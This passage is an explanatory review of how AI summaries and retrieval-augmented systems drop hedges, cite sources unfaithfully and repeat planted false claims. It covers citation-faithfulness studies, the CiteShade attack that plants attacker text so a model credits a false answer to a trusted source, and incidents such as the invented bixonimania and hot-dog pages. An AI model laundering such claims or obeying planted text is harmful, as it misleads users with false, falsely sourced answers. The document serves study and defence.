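A direct test of transmutation has to follow each hedge from the source to the summary. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) describes a way to do this for clinical notes. It counts how many uncertain diagnoses keep the same level of uncertainty, become more certain without becoming definite, become definite, or become more uncertain. Under this scheme, an assistant that changed "might waste as much as 20,000 litres" to "probably wastes 20,000 litres" would have made the claim more certain, and one that wrote "wastes 20,000 litres" would have made it definite. Counting changes in both directions matters because writers also add hedges, as some did in the irrigation literature.

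*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compares transcripts of Japanese medical videos with shortened versions. Summarizing reduced conversational hedges by more than it increased formal ones, so the shortened versions had fewer hedges overall. Informal warnings, like the blogger's remark that nobody had measured a drip properly, may be the most likely to be lost.

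Researchers' own writing also provides indirect evidence. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models became widely available, or about one fewer hedge for every 12 abstracts of 200 words. Models may have removed the hedges while polishing drafts, but authors may also have become bolder for other reasons, and the count doesn't distinguish necessary hedges from unnecessary ones.

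Newer models do well on narrower tasks. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports no invented or distorted statements from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in 75 answers to questions about research papers. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model, made seven. But the larger models tended to leave out more than the smaller ones, and a dropped caveat would presumably count as an omission, not a distortion.

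People still wrote somewhat better free-form summaries than the strong models of early 2026. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had readers rate human summaries against those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing who wrote which. Readers ranked the human summary above a given model's 66 to 90% of the time. On a five-point scale, people scored 0.17 to 0.51 higher on faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 higher on coherence. The ratings don't isolate how summaries handle hedges, but the results raise a concern about laundering by voice because these two models' summaries read more smoothly while being slightly less faithful.

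### Summaries of summaries

Several people have often restated a claim on the web before a retriever finds it. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, reproduced this process by having people write chains of summaries. They used 16 medical abstracts of about 2,000 characters each. One online worker cut an abstract to 1,000 characters, another cut that summary to 500, and so on through 250 and 125 to 64. Other workers summarised the original abstract directly to each length.

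Comparing the two groups shows how much damage comes from passing a text along rather than from shortening it. At the same length, the share of summaries that represented the conclusion correctly was about 25 percentage points lower in the chains. Conclusions were distorted more than details about the participants, although most readers want the conclusions. In one study, coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death before the researchers adjusted for smoking and other factors, and a lower risk afterwards. That qualification became harder to follow at each step, and the last summary in one chain contradicted the finding.

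Among workers who read the original, those who scored best on a quiz about the topic lost fewer facts than those who scored worst. In the chains, this difference was no longer significant, perhaps because an expert can't restore what an earlier writer left out.

Passing a text through an intermediate summary can also help preserve its facts. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues took the best summary of each abstract at each length and examined how the next worker summarised it. These workers preserved most kinds of facts at least as well as workers who had the original abstract, perhaps because a short text in plain words is easier to summarise than an abstract full of jargon. They did worse on the conclusion and the basic description of the treatment or exposure. A RAG system could therefore get background details more reliably from a good explainer page than from the research paper, but the main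 finding less reliably.

Language models may drift differently from people, because every step can repeat the same bias. In Peters and Chin-Yee's counts, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 medical abstracts that had restricted conclusions and narrowed 3 of the 20 that had generalized ones. As a rough projection, if those rates held at every step, the number of generalized conclusions out of 100 would rise from 20 to 65, 76 and 79, and level off at 80. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates, it would rise from 20 to 31, 38 and 43, and level off at 54.

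In this projection, most of the broadening by ChatGPT-4o happens in the first summary, while Claude's smaller bias builds up over several rounds. The levelling off depends on how often a model narrows a claim again, and three cases are a weak basis for estimating that rate. The rates would probably also change as the text became shorter. A later model that narrows a conclusion has no access to the original, so it may add a limit the researchers never stated.

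### Answering from snippets

A search snippet, the extract shown under a link, shortens the source further. If the assistant reads only the snippet, it misses any warning elsewhere on the page.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) measured how often this happens in *Retrieved but Not Read*. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive, so that a correct answer usually required up-to-date evidence. When GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its family, searched using OpenAI's own web search, it opened no page in 53.6% of cases.

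In one of these cases, they asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results and opened none. It said he was and cited PayPal's own website, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. The source was reputable and the page was presumably right when PayPal published it, so this is the kind of accidental error that a stale document can cause.

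The researchers then gave Luna and six open-weight set-ups the same ten saved search results for each question. The share of cases in which the model opened no page ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for qwen3-8b, and was 9.9% for Luna. Across all seven, 6.4% of answers based on snippets alone were outdated, compared with 1.3% of answers where the model opened a page and cited it. The cited page contradicted 6.4% of the snippet-only answers and 2.3% of the answers where the model had opened it. Walters and colleagues call such citations unfaithful, but under the distinction between correctness and faithfulness they are incorrect, however the model reached its answer.

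These are associations, and models may skip the page more often on particular kinds of question. Opening pages also does not always prevent contradicted citations. gpt-oss-120b almost always opened them, but its rate of contradicted citations was 3.6%, compared with 1.0% for Luna. Search still raised accuracy on true-or-false checks by 27 to 42 percentage points.

A further test comes closer to establishing cause. Gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page among the search results, and it opened no page in any of those 14 cases. When the researchers put the same page into the prompt, it endorsed none. For gpt-oss-20b, the number fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50.

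The much smaller qwen3-8b improved only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so including the page in its prompt was often not enough. To see why, Walters and colleagues estimated from the model's internal activity how strongly each layer favoured the old and new answers. The prompts were about footballers who had changed clubs, and contained both the current page and a line naming the old club. When the model failed, the new club was ahead partway through the upper layers, but the old one overtook it in the last few.

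## Whether the cited source is the one behind the answer

Researchers can measure citation correctness by comparing a statement with the page it cites. To measure citation faithfulness, they have to change what the model reads and see whether its answer or its citation changes.

### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of how correct an answer's citations are. Citation recall is the share of statements that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the statement they follow. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts as helping if no single citation supports the whole statement but its citations together do.

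Suppose an assistant makes four statements about dripping taps, with five citations:

| Statement | Cited pages | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| A worn washer is the usual cause of a drip. | Plumbing guide | Yes |
| A new washer costs about £1 and takes half an hour to fit. | Shop's price list, plumbing guide | Yes, the price by one page and the time by the other |
| Households should fix drips promptly. | Water agency | Yes |
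| A dripping tap wastes 20,000 litres a year. | Water agency | No |

Citations support three of the four statements, so recall is 3/4 = 0.75. Four of the five citations help, so precision is 4/5 = 0.80. If the assistant had left the last statement uncited, precision would rise to 1 and recall would stay at 0.75. If it had cited a household-tips site that copied the blog's figure, both scores would be 1 even though the figure would still be wrong.

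### Scores in 2023 and now

The first large tests date from 2023. Liu and colleagues had people check four AI search tools and found an average citation recall of 51.5% and precision of 74.5%. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automated the scoring with a model trained to decide whether one text implies another. ChatGPT at the time had a recall of 74% on factual questions with answers in Wikipedia, but only 51% on "how" and "why" questions from Reddit. Human checkers gave nearly the same scores.

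Scores for recent models still vary widely, partly because the tests count different things. *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 100 questions about individual scientific papers. A language model rated the answers' factual accuracy at 4.7 to 5.0 out of 5, but only 49 to 78% of the citations matched a passage listed in advance as evidence for the answer. This measure is stricter than ordinary precision, because an unlisted passage might also support the answer.

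The same test also required the models to quote the passages they cited. Software could find only 70 to 85% of these quotations in the papers, even after allowing for text garbled in PDF files. The accuracy ratings need some caution because a Gemini model gave them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the questions, received a perfect score.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports with citations. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the citations led to relevant pages, but the cited pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims. When the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

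These results may be too harsh. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the model may not have meant to cover. A language model then judged whether the sources supported the sentences and counted uncertain cases as failures. The sample also looks small, because the reported completion rates fit 30 questions per model better than the 130 the paper describes. By contrast, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which commercial tools had a citation accuracy of 78 to 94%.

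Human judgements are more convincing, but there are fewer of them. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition in which human assessors check sentences against the documents they cite. According to *Insider Knowledge* (2026), three versions of one team's system scored 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80 in that competition on a weighted form of precision. In a related competition with an automatic judge, the team's systems scored 0.97 to 0.99 after filtering out weak citations with a method that overlapped with the judge's own. A system can therefore get a near-perfect automatic score because its method resembles the judge's.

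For comparison, Baethge and Jergas estimated that human authors get 17% of quotations in medical texts wrong in some way, which corresponds roughly to a precision of 0.83. Some recent systems seem to have similar precision, and others much lower.

### How a model comes to cite a page

None of these scores shows why the model cited a particular page. Gao and colleagues tested citations added after the answer by having ChatGPT answer without documents, then citing the most similar passage for each sentence. On the Wikipedia questions, these answers contained 38% of the expected facts, compared with 40% when the model read retrieved passages first. But citation recall fell from 74% to 27%, because the answers were often right but didn't resemble any retrieved passage closely enough to match.

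Van Dort and Heuss looked for what inside Llama 3.1 8B triggers the citations it writes as part of an answer. They ran the same question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured whether this made the model more or less likely to cite.

One strong signal came from names that appeared in both the document and the question. For example, a question about the capital of Uganda is worded identically in both runs, but copying the model's internal state at the word "Uganda" from one run to the other could restore or remove the citation. The model seems to record at that word that the document mentions Uganda.

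The model's state at the answer itself, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on which document it cited. It probably would have been if the model cited documents because it had taken the answer from them. A model that chooses citations by topic might cite the water agency's page because it is about dripping taps, even if the figure came from the blog.

This evidence comes from one small model, mostly given one document at a time. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, so citing and answering may share more components than they found. When they strengthened the components involved in citing and tested the model on questions with several documents, the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. The components therefore affect citation in that setting too, but they don't explain most of the failures.

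### Moving a citation with a few words

A model's behaviour also provides evidence of whether its citations are faithful. If a model cites a document because it used that document, adding a stray phrase to a different one should not change which document it cites. Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained for RAG. They took a short phrase from a cited statement, appended it to another document, and asked the question again.

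When the statement reappeared, the model cited the altered document 57% of the time if that document was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time if it was random. Wallat and colleagues suspect that the model answers from memory and then looks for a passage with matching words, which they call post-rationalization.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B, using phrases of four words. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added a phrase from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still there.

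When they altered relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved for 9 to 15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set that used web pages. These rates are far below 57%, partly because Khan and Bhuyan included cases in which the statement did not reappear. The models also differ, and neither test included a recent large model.

Khan and Bhuyan also show why such tests need a control. When they added the phrase to a document that the model had already cited for something else, 79 to 90% of the new answers cited that document somewhere. Every original answer had cited it too, so this rate alone is not strong evidence of post-rationalization.

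Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None had detectably more faithful citations, and one was slightly worse on the web questions. The test could easily have missed a change of less than about seven percentage points, and the agents could not run their own searches, which they had done in training.

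The tests show that matching words can lead a model to cite a document, so a page that happens to repeat the wording of a false claim might be cited for an answer that came from somewhere else. A moved citation does not prove that the model answered from memory. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that once the phrase is in the altered document, citing that document could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

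### Repairing the citation but keeping the error

A developer can also correct citations after the model has written its answer. In *CiteFix*, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) found that many statements unsupported by the cited document appeared in another document that the system had retrieved. For one of their models, this was true of about 80% of the facts missing from the cited document.

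CiteFix splits the answer into statements and scores how similar each one is to every retrieved document. It then replaces each statement's citations with the same number of documents, choosing the most similar ones. The simplest score counts shared words, and a better one also gives a little weight to how well the document matches the user's question. A third version uses a trained model to compare the meaning of words in context.

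The two best versions raised the share of correctly cited facts by about 14% in relative terms. The word-based version, which compares shared words, took about 0.015 seconds per statement, while asking a language model to choose took 1.6 seconds. But the evaluation used only 50 questions, and the word-based version made citations worse for a newer model that already cited well.

Repairing a citation leaves the text of the answer unchanged. In the dripping-tap example, CiteFix would probably move the citation from the agency's page to the blog, since only the blog contains the figure. The reader could then see where the number came from, so the repair would undo the laundering by citation. But the answer would still state as fact that a dripping tap wastes 20,000 litres a year.

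Repairing a citation can also attach a more reputable source to a false claim. Suppose the agency publishes a page explaining why the popular figure of 20,000 litres is wrong. That page contains nearly all the words in the false claim, so a method that matches sources by shared words might cite it as support. A statement the model invented also keeps a citation, because the method replaces citations but never removes them. Guo warns that a repaired citation could hide an attacker's control over the answer, but did not test this.

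### One planted source among three

Guo built an attack, CiteShade, to produce citation laundering. Each test question comes with two genuine sources, which contain the evidence for the correct answer, and a third that the attacker controls. The attacker chooses a wrong answer for the model to give and one of the genuine sources for it to cite.

CiteShade keeps PoisonedRAG's retrieval and generation conditions and adds the condition that the model must cite the chosen source. That source is relevant and trusted but contains no evidence for the wrong answer. Guo tested six open-weight models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of two collections.

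On the reference model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the main attack raised the share of responses with the attacker's answer from 1% to 68%, even though the correct evidence was still present. Shuffling the words of the original third source left the share at 1%, so the effect came from the content of the planted text. However, the model had answered only 46% of the questions correctly before the attack, so at least 22 of the 68 successes were on questions it had already got wrong.

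Steering the citation was harder. The reference model cited the chosen source in 25% of responses both with and without the attack. In 13% of responses it gave the attacker's answer and cited that source, which Guo calls the citation laundering rate. These are the results for all six models on the first collection:

| Model | Cites the chosen source without an attack | Gives the attacker's answer | Gives it and cites the chosen source |
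|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 48% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25% | 68% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 36% | 85% | 64% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 88% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60% | 80% | 9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 65% | 91% | 30% |

A model that almost never cites can't launder much, as the first row shows. But among the other five models, the results of the main attack don't support Guo's conclusion that models that cite more are more vulnerable. Qwen3 8B cites readily and had the lowest laundering rate of the five, while Gemma 4 E4B cites less and had by far the highest.

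The highest rate in any test was 84%, also with Gemma 4 E4B, but the planted text in that version included explicit instructions to the model, unlike the main attack. This is prompt injection, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of false statements alone.

### Measuring which source drove the answer

The laundering rate alone doesn't establish that the attacker's text caused the wrong answer. To test this, Guo removes one source at a time and measures how much the model's answer changes. The influence of source i is

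Δ_i = KL( p(· | Q, S) ‖ p(· | Q, S without S_i) ),

where Q is the question, S is the set of sources and p gives the probabilities of possible answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The calculation covers the words of the answer but skips the citation markers.

If the model cites source b, the causal citation gap is

max_i Δ_i − Δ_b.

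One measure of whether the cited source is the one behind the answer is the influence of the most influential source minus the influence of the cited source. The difference is zero when the model cites the most influential source.

Suppose an assistant reads the repair blog, the water agency's page and a page about washers, and has to choose between 20,000 and 5,000 litres. With all three pages, it gives 20,000 a probability of 0.9. Removing each page in turn might give these results:

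| Page removed | New probability of 20,000 | Influence of the page |
|---|---|---|
| Blog | 0.10 | 1.76 |
| Water agency | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Washers | 0.90 | 0 |

The blog's influence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76. The gap is 1.76 − 0.01 = 1.75 if the assistant cites the agency and 0 if it cites the blog.

Guo applied this measure to the 13 responses in which the main attack had produced both the wrong answer and the intended citation. The attacker's text was the most influential source in only five, so requiring causation lowered the laundering rate from 13% to 5%. In seven of the other eight, the cited source had the most influence.

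Guo describes the citation in those seven cases as honest. But the cited source contains no evidence for the wrong answer, so these are dead-end citations. They would mislead a reader just as much, and they are still laundering by citation in the broader sense.

The 5% may also underestimate the attacker's role. Influence is measured over the whole answer, so a genuine source that shapes most of the wording could outscore the text that supplied the false fact. For five other versions of the attack, Guo measured only how much removing each source reduced the probability of the wrong answer. The attacker's text had the largest effect in all 20 successful attacks examined for each version. Removing it typically made the wrong answer about 50 to 120 times less likely, while removing the other sources made almost no difference.

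### How far the CiteShade results go

The main attack relied on knowing how the system labelled and ordered its sources. Someone who contributes a page to a website would seldom know either. Even without an attack, the reference model cited the first source in 6% of responses and the second in 25%. In most versions of the attack, moving the chosen source from first to second position at least tripled the laundering rate.

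This sensitivity to order limits the attack, but it also suggests that the citations are not very faithful, because a model that cited the sources it used would not favour one position in the order so strongly.

Every context contained three sources, and the experimenters inserted the planted text themselves. In a separate retrieval test, the texts written for the attack ranked in the top five 97% of the time, but the corpus held only about 500 documents. None of the six models was large, so the results don't show how a leading commercial model would behave.

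The counts are also small. With 13 cases in 100 questions, sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 8 to 21%. Guo also counted any mention of the wrong answer, which produced apparent laundering on the second collection even without an attack. Qwen3 8B's rate on that collection was 13% before the attack and 19% after it, so most of the 19% may be unrelated to the planted text.

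CiteShade is therefore good evidence that a small model can take a false claim from one document and credit it to a different, trusted one, but weak evidence of how often a real system would do this.

### Checking support and checking influence

One defence is to check whether each cited source supports the claim it is cited for. Guo had a separate language model do this, and it rejected the citations in 11 of the 13 laundered responses from the main attack. It also rejected 29 of 49 responses with citations that the reference model had written without an attack, a false-positive rate of 59%. Many of these false positives involved sentences that only stated where the information came from, so the checker had no factual claim to verify.

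The 59% may be too high because Guo treats all 49 responses as legitimate. The model had answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, so some of those citations may have deserved rejection. Another checker might also do better, since the automatic scorer used by Gao and colleagues agreed with human judgements of citation recall 85% of the time.

Even an ideal support check could show that the agency's page doesn't contain the figure of 20,000 litres, but not that the blog supplied it.

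Guo's alternative is to check influence by deletion. The system removes each source in turn, calculates the causal citation gap, and flags the response if the gap exceeds a threshold. For the reference model, Guo set the threshold at zero, because at least 95% of its responses without an attack had no gap. When the system flags a response, it removes the most influential source and answers again. These are the results for two attacks on that model:

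| Attack | Laundered responses flagged | False-positive rate | Laundering rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main attack | 6 of 13 (46%) | 15% | 13% → 7% |
| Explicit instructions | 10 of 13 (77%) | 6% | 13% → 3% |

The check did not reduce accuracy on questions without an attack, and the second answer was correct in about 40% of flagged cases. In the seven cases of the main attack that the check missed, the cited source had the most influence, so the gap was zero and a lower threshold could not have caught them.

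The full check runs the model once with all the sources, then once more for each source with that source removed. That takes four runs for three sources and would take eleven for ten. A shorter version that tests only the most likely sources needs three or four runs, but it flagged only 5 of the 13 laundered responses from the main attack.

The check worked worst on models that cited often. Qwen3 4B and Phi-4-mini had large gaps even without an attack, presumably because they often cited sources other than the ones that influenced them most. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging most of those ordinary responses caught no laundering, while a threshold of zero gave false-positive rates of 28 to 45%. When an attacker who knew about the check adapted the planted text, the reference model's laundering rate rose to 21% before the check and 12% after it.

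Deleting one source at a time also works poorly when several documents contain the same error, as they do after amplification. Suppose the assistant had retrieved both the blog and a household-tips site that copied it. Removing either page would leave the other, and the probability of 20,000 litres might stay close to 0.9. Each page would then appear to have almost no influence, although together they determined the answer. Removing both would reveal their combined influence, but the system would first have to work out that one had copied the other.

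## False claims planted in, or picked up by, live systems

Guo could delete a source and run the same model again. People outside a company can rarely do this with its public chatbot, but they can invent a claim, publish it, and see whether it appears in an answer. If nobody else would have made the claim, an answer that contains it probably traces back to the planted page, and the dates of the page and the answer limit how the claim could have got from one to the other.

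### An invented eye disease

In early 2024, a Swedish team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens turns the eyelids pink. She told Scientific American (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*) that she wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in a language model's answers. She made up a university and a researcher to add credibility, and mentioned the disease in several places so that it would seem established.

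The first blog post went up on 16 March 2024. Two preprints, which are papers posted online without peer review, followed on 26 April and 6 May. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports two blog posts and two preprints in all, and translates the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, as "lying loser". At least one of the preprints contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

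A hurried reader could still miss that the second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), is a joke. Its abstract describes a randomised trial with fifty participants, a control group and a highly significant result. The clues in the abstract take some knowledge to spot. It mentions skin types Q and Z, but the real scale runs from I to VI, and the wavelengths it gives for blue light actually run from green to red. The authors don't call the participants "made-up individuals" until the methods section, or thank the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding the study until the end.

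The preprint also includes an invented research history for bixonimania. Three of its nine references are to articles with the word in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team had published the word. A system that retrieved only the abstract or a chunk of the discussion would find what appears to be a normal study that builds on earlier research.

### What the chatbots answered

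*Nature* published the story on 7 April 2026, in a feature by Chris Stokel-Walker. According to Smithsonian magazine, chatbots were already describing the fake disease, bixonimania, in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* adds Perplexity to the list.

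The disease came up less readily from symptoms alone. When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids without naming the disease, she first got suggestions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania appeared only after she ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen and blue-light glasses. Someone who just asked about sore eyes would probably have seen several real conditions first.

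Two years later, the answers were still inconsistent. In March 2026, ChatGPT told Nature that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it described the disease as real. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information.

Several systems gave correct answers after Nature's feature came out, but by then they could find news articles and a Wikipedia entry that described the disease as fake. Their correct answers therefore don't show that they had become better at judging the preprints.

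### The dermatologists who cited it

At least one group of human researchers also took the disease to be real. In November 2024, the peer-reviewed journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in northern India. In one sentence, they call bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, link it to blue light, and cite the second preprint.

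The preprint does make the claim that Banchhor and colleagues cite it for, but some details differ in their paper. They wrote that further research on the mechanism was under way, whereas the preprint's invented authors had written only that it was "warranted". They also defined dark circles as brown or dark brown patches, although the fictitious patients had pink eyelids.

This sentence lends support to one of the article's findings, though most of the article doesn't depend on it. Patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, and those with mild ones averaged 3.1. Banchhor and colleagues conclude that long screen time contributes to the condition, although their study had no control group and couldn't establish cause. The sentence about bixonimania comes next, and the paragraph's only reference is the fake trial.

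Smithsonian magazine takes such citations as a sign that the researchers had not read the preprints, but the dermatologists may have read just the abstract of the one they cited. They may have found it through a chatbot or through an ordinary search for blue light and eyelids.

Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publication, when Nature asked about it. According to Tangermann, the retraction notice cites "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". The preprint server has removed both preprints.

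Osmanovic Thunström believes the article made chatbots treat the disease as more real because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. That would be laundering by citation, with a human author supplying the more reputable source. The effect is plausible but remains a guess, because she doesn't describe comparing answers from before and after the article appeared.

### Telling retrieval from training

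Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment with training in mind. She expected her pages to enter Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that developers use to train language models. In the interview she also mentions that chatbots now take information from the live web. The two routes leave different traces:

| Observation | If the claim comes through retrieval | If the claim comes through training |
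|---|---|---|
| Time from publication to the first false answer | Hours to weeks | Usually months, and only in a newly trained model |
| Same model with search switched off | Claim disappears | Claim usually remains |
| False page removed from the index | Claim disappears, unless copies remain | Claim remains |

The timing of the April 2024 answers suggests that the systems retrieved the false claims rather than learning them in training. The answers came within about six weeks of the first blog post, and developers normally need longer than that to collect text, train a model on it and release the model. The blog posts alone may have been enough to produce some of the answers, since the first preprint was at most a few days old and the second did not yet exist.

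A third possibility is that a model accepted the question's premise without having seen the planted pages. A model could have guessed everything in Copilot's remark from a question about a disease called bixonimania. Gemini's reference to blue light is better evidence that the planted pages had reached it, unless the user had already mentioned blue light.

By March 2026, the claim could have come through either route, because developers had released many new models whose training data might include the preprints or the Cureus article. ChatGPT's answer may have reversed within a few days because it searched the web on only one occasion, because it found different pages, or because its answers vary by chance. Repeating the question many times with search on and off would help to separate these explanations.

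### A hot-dog champion

The false claim's route is much clearer in a journalist's test from February 2026. Thomas Germain, who covers technology for the BBC, had heard from Lily Ray, a search-rankings specialist, that people were changing chatbots' answers just by publishing a page on their own websites. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes posting an article on his personal site ranking technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs, with himself first. The others were a mix of invented reporters and real ones who had given permission.

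Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) describes a web page that falsely presented its writer as a hot dog eating champion and cited an invented championship in South Dakota. The page took 20 minutes to write. Within a day, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated the claim, while Anthropic's Claude did not. A day is far too short to train and release a new model, so the three systems must have found the page through search.

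Germain planted a second page, about traffic police who were hula-hooping champions. During the interview, after the BBC had published his story, the presenter searched Google for the topic. The AI Overview cited Germain's site and described two of his invented officers as real people. The citation correctly identified the origin of the claim, and a reader who followed it would have found a journalist's personal website, but the AI Overview presented the claim as Google's own.

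Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. The hula-hoop answer was still appearing at the time of the interview, so the publicity had not led Google to remove everything he had planted.

Others use the same method to make money. Germain found answers about health products and personal finance that drew on companies' promotional pages, including one that relied on a fake study a company had posted online. State-linked networks that publish false stories in bulk have political reasons to do the same.

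### A false death report with a real broadcaster's link

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers above the search results, stated that Donald Trump and his vice-president, JD Vance, had died of rabies. Both were alive. Users of r/poisonai, a Reddit group, had made the story up as a joke, and a fake local news site called WKNA49 had published it as a genuine report before Search Assist repeated it.

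*Incident 1644* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records two citations under the answer. One led to the WKNA49 article and the other to an unrelated report by the American broadcaster ABC News. This second, dead-end citation is the clearest example among these cases of laundering by citation, because a reader who glanced at the sources would have seen a well-known news organisation beside a station they had probably never heard of.

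Search Assist may have used more sources than it cited. *When the Internet Lies to AI*, a blog post about the case, lists Reddit posts among the answer's sources, but neither visible link led to Reddit. According to DuckDuckGo's help page, each answer links to one or two sources, so a third would not have been linked.

Accounts of the case disagree about how the false story reached DuckDuckGo's AI. *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the error to poisoned training data. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated, so a language model may have wrongly explained another AI system's mistake.

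The evidence suggests that the false claim came from retrieval rather than training. DuckDuckGo says Search Assist scans the web for relevant content and writes its answer from what it finds. The answer dated Trump's supposed death to 7 June, and the database dates the incident to 25 June. Unless the hoaxers wrote the story well before 7 June, there was hardly time to train a model on it.

DuckDuckGo responded that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". It fixed the result and said it planned updates. The fix is little evidence of whether the false claim came from a web page or from training, since a company can block a single answer in either case. But if the company had believed the OECD entry, it might have started looking for a different model when it needed to change which pages Search Assist relied on.

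A false premise in a question can lead a retriever to the few pages that share it, even on a widely covered subject where thousands of other pages show that it is wrong. Journalists report on Trump every day, but in one screenshot of the answer, the user had asked when he died of rabies. Ordinary news reports about a living president don't discuss his death from rabies, so the hoax pages matched the question far better than accurate ones did.

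### Jokes and rumours nobody planted for AI

Google's AI Overviews made similar mistakes soon after their wide launch in 2024, although nobody had planted false claims for them to pick up. One user complained that cheese kept sliding off homemade pizza, and the answer suggested mixing in glue. Another asked how many rocks to eat in a day and was told that geologists at the University of California, Berkeley recommended at least one small rock. The glue suggestion came from an old joke on Reddit, and the rock advice came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

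*Your Guide to the New Google Search Results*, from AARP, an American organisation for older people, explains that Google's AI takes information from search results and may confuse satire with fact. The rock answer repeated The Onion's invented geologists without the satirical setting, so what The Onion's readers would recognise as a joke looked like a reference to scientific advice.

Both jokes were years old, so a model could have learned them in training or found them through search. Unlike with the hot-dog page, the dates alone can't show which happened, but the design of AI Overviews makes retrieval more likely.

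A false answer about a recent event is easier to trace, because the model could not have learned it in earlier training. In August 2025, after the death of Jeff Bezos's mother, an AI Overview repeated rumours about her funeral, which had not yet taken place. It said that Elon Musk had attended and that Eminem had sung "Mockingbird". Whoever started the rumours may only have wanted human readers to click on them.

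### Failed plants and easy questions

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take Germain's title by publishing a page claiming she had won a later contest in Paris, but the AI answer still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was because his claim now appeared in several places, including his BBC article, which repeated it to say it was false. If he is right, the correction helped the error persist, much as critiques of the Hawthorne effect ended up cited in support of it. But Germain couldn't remember whether the answer came from Google or ChatGPT, and Notopoulos's page may have just ranked lower.

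People heard about this failure because a journalist tried to copy a famous success. Most people whose planted page never appears in an answer have nothing to report, so three successes might produce the same news stories whether three people tried or a hundred did. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate a success rate. They do prove that a false page can change a live system's answer, and the hot-dog case also shows how.

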